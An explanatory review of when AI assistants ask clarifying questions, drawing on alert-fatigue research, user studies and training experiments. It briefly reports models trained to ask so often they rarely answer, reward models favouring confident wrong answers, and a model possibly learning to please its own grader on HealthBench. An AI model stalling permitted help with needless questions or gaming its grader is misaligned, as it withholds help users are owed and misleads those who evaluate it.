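Prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Doctors see so many that they start dismissing them without much thought, a problem known as alert fatigue. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides were reasonable, because the doctor already knew about the risk or the warning didn't fit the patient, but repeatedly dismissing warnings for good reasons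 also teaches people to ignore them.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied reminders shown to primary care clinicians in the United States. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional one during the same visit. Visits with many reminders may differ in other ways, so the extra reminders may not explain the whole drop.

Software can make a warning much harder to dismiss, but this can be dangerous. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin together with an antibiotic that can raise the risk of bleeding. Doctors dropped the second drug after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% under usual practice. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it.

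An assistant that withholds all advice until the user answers its questions could be dangerous in an emergency. When minutes matter, it should give the urgent instruction first, as ambulance dispatchers do.

Most people ask about medicines far less often than a doctor prescribes them, so they won't tire of questions about pregnancy as quickly. But many use the same assistant every day for other things. If it keeps asking which font they want or how formal an email should be, they may get used to tapping the first option, even when it asks about blood thinners. No trial has tested this. If it happens, too many trivial questions would make the important ones less effective, and a developer that looked only at health chats would miss the cause.

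### Checking less after answering a question

Questions can make people too willing to accept the answer that follows. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant helped 180 people with everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half got a recommendation immediately, and half answered two questions about their preferences first. Two of the three recommendations each participant saw broke a requirement stated at the start.

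In one task, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that suited their answer but would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
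| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check. They accepted 60% of flawed recommendations unchanged when the error was in the part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled. Alternatively, people may have relaxed because the recommendation matched the preference they had just given. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

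Participants didn't have to live in the flat or fit the lock, so they may have checked less carefully than in real life. But the result supports the earlier worry that a pharmacist who asks only about age leaves the customer more confident than one who asks nothing. Suppose a user mentions the blood thinner apixaban in her first message, and the assistant asks her age, then gives the ordinary adult dose. The question would make the reply seem more personal, and she might be less likely to notice that it had ignored the apixaban.

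Satisfaction scores rose, so they won't reveal this drawback. A developer that tests clarifying questions by asking users whether they liked them could make its assistant more pleasant but less safe.

### Whether people want to be asked

Despite these drawbacks, many people like being asked about their health. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google in which people discussed their own health questions with chatbots. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked several questions before answering over one that answered immediately and asked afterwards. One participant said that asking first made it more like talking to a doctor.

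The second study used longer replies with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one participant in ten directly answered them. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as things to think about rather than reply to. Participants still said they valued the long answers. Google's researchers then put the answer in a separate column to make the questions stand out.

In the fourth study, 130 people compared this design with an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They preferred the new design for helpfulness, relevant questions and advice that fitted their situation, but had no clear preference on efficiency, ease of use or which they would choose next time. People can therefore find questions helpful without being eager to answer them again. The two versions also differed in layout, and the study measured people's opinions of the advice, not whether it was right.

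The German survey by Haug and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in November 2024 and another 1,000 a year later. In the second survey, 64% could easily imagine a chatbot taking their medical history at a doctor's practice, and 59% could imagine it at home before an appointment. Three-quarters favoured storing the answers in their electronic health record. Haug and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people most often perceived insufficient questioning during the medical history as the safety problem in outpatient care.

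In 2025, 57% of respondents had never entered their medical history on a device at a practice, so their answers were hypothetical. Respondents were picturing a chatbot that prepares them for a doctor's appointment. Questions are easier to accept in that setting than when they only delay an answer about ibuprofen. The survey was online and included nobody over 74, so it left out many of the people who take the most medicines.

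Programmers also want their coding agents to ask some questions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched their agent's output and stepped in when needed, and they wanted it to pause at the kinds of points where they had seen agents go wrong. Asking can also save users from having to correct the agent later. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, although a question would have prevented only some of those corrections.

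### Who pays when everyone is asked

In the invented example of 1,000 women who ask about ibuprofen, 983 don't mention being pregnant. Asking them all would identify 19 who are pregnant and don't know it matters, so about 52 women answer for each one whose advice changes. At five seconds each, those 52 answers take a little over four minutes in total, which seems a short time to spend for a useful warning.

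This is harder to judge because some people leave instead of answering. If one woman in 20 closes the chat, 49 go without advice so that about 18 can get a warning. Nearly all of the 49 could have taken the usual dose safely, so most will lose little. But someone who reads English slowly or is in severe pain will find a question harder to answer, and a woman hiding a pregnancy has more reason to leave. A rule meant to protect vulnerable people could therefore drive them away at a higher rate than others.

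Asking everyone the same question can also look absurd. In 2022, British newspapers reported that a clinic in Scotland turned away a 66-year-old man who had given 125 pints of blood because he wouldn't say whether he was pregnant. The service asked every donor so that staff wouldn't have to judge who might be pregnant or single anyone out, but it turned away a willing donor over a question whose answer couldn't have changed the decision.

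Burdening 51 people with a question for the sake of one can be fair, because they are not always the same 51. A man who answers a needless question about blood thinners this year may have kidney disease in ten years, and most people at some point belong to a group that the usual advice doesn't suit. The burden still isn't shared equally, since a healthy 25-year-old will answer many questions before one helps him. The exchange is fair only if each question is short and the assistant skips those already answered in the conversation.

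### The case for answering first

The best argument for answering first is that it helps everyone, including those who would have left if questioned first. Most people who ask about ibuprofen can take the usual dose, and they get their answer immediately. The others see a warning that lists the relevant facts, which they can apply privately or write back about. The assistant also doesn't hold back information that is printed on the packet anyway. Google's final design also gave an answer immediately, with the questions beside it, and people found it more helpful than the ordinary chatbot.

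This argument is convincing when the user can easily undo a wrong first answer, such as a guess at the wrong Rochester. It is weaker when the question is about a medicine, because the user may take the tablets before reading the rest of the reply. Google's second study showed that people easily miss questions in a long reply, and its final design avoided this with a second column, which most chat apps don't have. The warning also helps only people who realise it applies to them.

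An assistant can start with the advice that is safe for nearly everyone and hold back only the part that depends on the missing fact. For the sore back, it could write, "Keep moving gently if you can, and try a heat pack. Before I suggest a dose of ibuprofen, could you be pregnant, and do you take any other medicines, such as a blood thinner?" Users have to answer one short message before getting the dose, but those who leave without replying still have some useful advice and a hint about what to check on the packet.

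## Training models to ask when it matters

Few assistants would give safe general advice and then ask about pregnancy unless told to, probably partly because of how developers train them. Several research groups have tried to change this by rewarding models for good questions, and the results depend heavily on what earns the reward.

### Why ordinary training favours a guess

After a model has learned to write from a huge collection of text, developers usually have people compare pairs of replies, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Suppose a rater compares two replies to a question about dosage: "Take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day" and "Who is it for, and could they be pregnant?" The first looks more helpful because the second seems to delay the answer. The rater never sees the rest of the conversation, so the clarifying question gets no credit for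 the better answer it would have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models tend to pick one reading of an ambiguous request and answer it.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplies code that also strips out punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The other reply asks about the user's preferences. A language model that scored both for helpfulness rated the incorrect code higher.

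Reward models, which learn people's preferences and then score replies during training, have a related fault. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all the reward models it tested scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they expressed uncertainty. A clarifying question isn't a hedge, but a model that learns to avoid sounding unsure will probably ask fewer questions too.

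Many benchmarks have the same effect because they mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the best strategy under this marking is never to abstain, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also argues that this marking rewards guessing. As Elfeki and colleagues note, an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly gets the same mark as one that would have asked.

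It is harder to say how much of the problem these incentives cause. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, deleted details from real requests and found that none of seven models asked about more than 11% of them. When an instruction encouraged questions, one model asked them on 47% of the vaguest requests, up from 2%. The researchers take this as evidence that training had suppressed an existing ability. But the model also asked questions on 43% of complete requests, up from 1.6%, so it had not become much better at telling when to ask. Similarly, the models Su and Cardie tested often called clear questions ambiguous.

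### Judging a reply by the conversation that follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy was to judge a clarifying question by the answer it leads to. They used trivia questions with several possible answers and simulated users who each wanted a different one. For each trivia question, a model proposed several clarifying questions and a direct answer. Each simulated user replied to each clarifying question, and the model then answered that user. They ranked the clarifying questions and the direct answer by the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted, with ties going to the direct answer. They then trained the model on these rankings.

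The table shows the results for Llama 3, one of three small models they trained. The F1 score measures how closely the model's answers match the ones users expected, and a perfect score is 100.

| Version of the model | Average replies per conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, before any training on rankings | 2 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | 2 | 30.9 |
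| Always asks, trained on how conversations ended | 2 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on how conversations ended | 1.57 | 29.1 |

Training on outcomes clearly improved the questions, while the ordinary reward model, trained on ratings of single replies, helped Llama 2 but not Llama 3. Deciding when to ask was harder. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask agreed with human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. Asking also raised scores on questions with only one right answer. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted, so their replies may have contained hints, although the researchers removed any reply that gave the answer away.

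This ranking counts every user equally, which could be a problem for medicines. Suppose 4 of 100 users asking about ibuprofen are pregnant. Giving the usual adult dose without asking is right for the other 96, so it scores 96. Asking a clarifying question first scores 100 if everyone then gets good advice. But if the model misunderstands the replies of five users who aren't pregnant, asking scores 95 and ranks below answering directly, even though all four pregnant users got good advice.

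In CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues looked further ahead by simulating the next few turns after each possible reply. They scored the whole conversation on whether it achieved the user's goal, how much text the user had to read and write, and how engaging another model rated it. In the programming example, the reply that asked a question scored much higher.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way and then had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with either the trained model or one of two untrained versions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the ordinary version. The other untrained version had instructions to ask questions, and a participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Someone who used the trained model also had to repeat information, so training hadn't completely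 solved the problem.

On a separate test of ambiguous questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53%, up from 16% before training. It also answered 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. If nine out of ten requests were clear, it would ask about five needless questions for every useful one.

### When asking pays as well as answering

De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026) show in *ProactiveBench* that the size of the reward for asking matters a great deal. Their test gives a model a picture that doesn't show enough, such as one of an object hidden behind blocks. The model can name the object, say it doesn't know, or ask the user to do something helpful, such as moving the blocks. They trained two small models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several replies and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn the most. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong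 answer or "I don't know" earned 0, and a suitable request for help earned 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The training used roughly 27,000 examples, according to The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*.

The results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, were as follows:

| Reward for a request | Average accuracy | Average requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0% | 0.4 |
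| 0.5 | 37.4% | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 38.6% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 17.2% | 15.1 |

When a request for help earned the same reward as a correct answer, the model asked repeatedly and rarely answered. On one of the seven kinds of task, which uses video frames, it made 18.6 requests on average and its accuracy fell to 5.4%, less than half its level before training. The Decoder reports the 5.4% without mentioning that it comes from a single kind of task.

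A model trained this way learns to ask whenever it expects a higher reward for asking than for answering. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward for answering is simply the chance of being right. For a model that is 80% sure of its answer:

- **If a request earns 0.5,** answering is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the model should answer.
- **If a request earns 1,** answering is still worth only 0.8, so the model should ask.

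The reward for asking therefore sets how confident the model has to be before it answers. With a reward of 0.5, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a reward of 1, it has no reason to answer unless it is certain.

De Min and colleagues also trained on single turns, so each exercise ended when the model asked for help, and it never had to use the help it got. In the test, it had to answer eventually. Methods that look ahead avoid this problem because they reward a question only if the conversation goes better afterwards. Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a question raises the chance of one from 80% to 95% but carries a penalty of 0.05. The expected reward is then 0.90 for asking and 0.80 for answering now. Asking the same question again would subtract another 0.05 without improving the chance of a right answer.

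The calculation shows which behavior the reward favors, but not how strongly a model will adopt it. The other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, did best when requests and correct answers earned the same reward, with 40.7% accuracy and 3.7 requests per task. When a picture is clear, both choices then earn about 1, so the reward strongly favors neither, and small differences between models may determine which habit they learn. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), admitting uncertainty also earned as much as a correct answer. The model could have abstained every time, but it did so on 55% of one set of questions and 27.5% of another, mostly where it would have been wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

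### Rewarding questions about the missing facts

Elfeki and colleagues, who created HiL-Bench, trained Qwen3 32B to ask about the right things by giving it tasks with planted gaps. The model earned 0.3 for each question about a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. This scheme is a version of precision and recall that gives the model feedback after every question.

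The model trained on 120 tasks in either software engineering or database queries, with 30 others in each field held back for testing. It got better at both asking questions and completing the tasks, even though it wasn't rewarded for completing them. Training on database queries also improved its questions about software, and vice versa. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of noticing what it can't work out for itself. But both fields involve code and the same tool for asking questions, so the skill might not carry over to a conversation about back pain.

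If a task has four gaps, their reward gives 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end for finding one, so a question is worth asking when it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. If only a "yes" counted as finding a gap, asking about pregnancy when its probability is 4% would lose points on average. As with Ask-F1, the remedy is to count a useful "no" too.

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, with a checklist for each request. Their test, AskBench, consists of ordinary exam questions with details removed or false claims added. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. The checklist lists what the model has to find out, and another model plays the user and marks the replies.

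Before the last turn, the model earned 1 point for a question that covered the whole checklist and 0.8 for one that covered part of it. It lost 0.8 for a question that covered none of it and 2 for answering early. On the last turn, it earned 1 for a correct answer, lost 1 for a wrong answer, and lost 2 for asking another question.

Training raised the model's accuracy on requests with missing details from 33% to 62%. Among conversations where it gave an answer, the share in which it had obtained everything on the checklist rose from 21% to 68%. It asked a needless question in only 3% of conversations. A second version, trained on requests with false claims, corrected all of them in 89% of its answered conversations, up from 19%, but asked needless questions in 46%. It was also less accurate on these requests than the version trained on missing details (55% against 63%), so correcting every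 false claim did not guarantee a right answer.

Training on missing details also made the model ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of tasks, the share of clear requests it answered directly fell from 100% to 62.5%. There may have been only eight clear requests, since every rate reported for them is a multiple of one-eighth. The drop isn't surprising, though, because the model had little opportunity to learn that some requests are complete. Every training request had something missing or wrong, and the reward penalized any early answer.

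### Asking less often but better

Zhang, Bao and colleagues report the best balance so far. For each training request, they mapped out possible questions, what each would reveal and which further questions could follow. The model learned to prefer questions that revealed more and led to a better final answer. After training, Qwen3.5-27B asked clarifying questions on 88% to 91% of vague requests and only 5.2% of complete ones. On ambiguous trivia questions, which it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification just 16% of the time, up from 1%.

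Many of their vague requests, such as "Help me work on this article," are obviously incomplete, unlike the ibuprofen request. Their reward also counts each missing detail equally, whether it is the number of bullet points in a summary or something that affects safety.

Some questions are relevant but useless because the user can't answer them. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to choose questions by how much a fact affects the task and whether the user is likely to know it. On software tasks, it matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions, as judged by another model. An assistant could likewise ask which medicines a user takes regularly but not about kidney function, which many people with kidney disease couldn't report accurately.

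A model can also have a high success rate while asking many unnecessary questions. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), K2-Think V2 had a fairly high success rate but a strongly negative overall score because it took too many turns. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) mentions a method by Berant and others that lets a developer adjust the penalty for asking a question. This could be useful for an assistant that handles both emails and medicines, since the developer could set a low penalty when the assistant is about to recommend a dose and a high one when it is choosing a greeting.

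### Harm, real users and health advice

None of these training experiments weights a missing fact by the harm it could cause. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, asking a question earns 0.5 and a wrong answer loses *H*. The model should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 0.5/(1 + *H*). If *H* is 0, as it might be for a question about who played Annie, the threshold is 50%. If *H* is 50, as it might be for a question about a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy, the threshold is about 1%, so the model should ask whether the user is pregnant even if the chance is only 4%. If the rewards were the same for every topic, a model that asked often enough about medicines would ask far too often about films.

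Rare facts also make training harder. If 4% of simulated users are pregnant, asking about pregnancy will seldom make a difference during training. A designer could make 40% of them pregnant and reduce *H* from 50 to 5. The average penalty for guessing would stay at 2, and the model would get ten times as many examples of pregnant users. But the model might also learn that pregnancy is common, so the designer would need to test it on a realistic mix of users.

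All these methods trained models with simulated users or fixed rewards, so no real person decided whether a question was worth answering. Zhang, Bao and colleagues say their gains are probably an upper bound, because their simulated user always cooperates. CollabLLM's trial involved people, but they were writing documents, where they could see and correct a wrong guess. They also had to continue for at least eight turns, so the trial couldn't show how many would have left when the assistant asked a question.

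The evidence on health advice is thin. Zhao and colleagues report that the model trained on missing details scored 0.606 on 500 HealthBench conversations, up from 0.526. But the same model graded these conversations and supplied the rewards during training, so the trained model may partly have learned to give answers that the grader scores highly. Its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, also rose from 65% to 94%, and the version trained on false claims reached 99%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better clarifying questions can't explain these gains, because the exam questions are already complete. The training may have taught the models medicine, or some of the exam questions may have resembled the training material. The HealthBench gain could have similar causes, and it doesn't show that the model would ask a patient about the fact that makes a dose unsafe.
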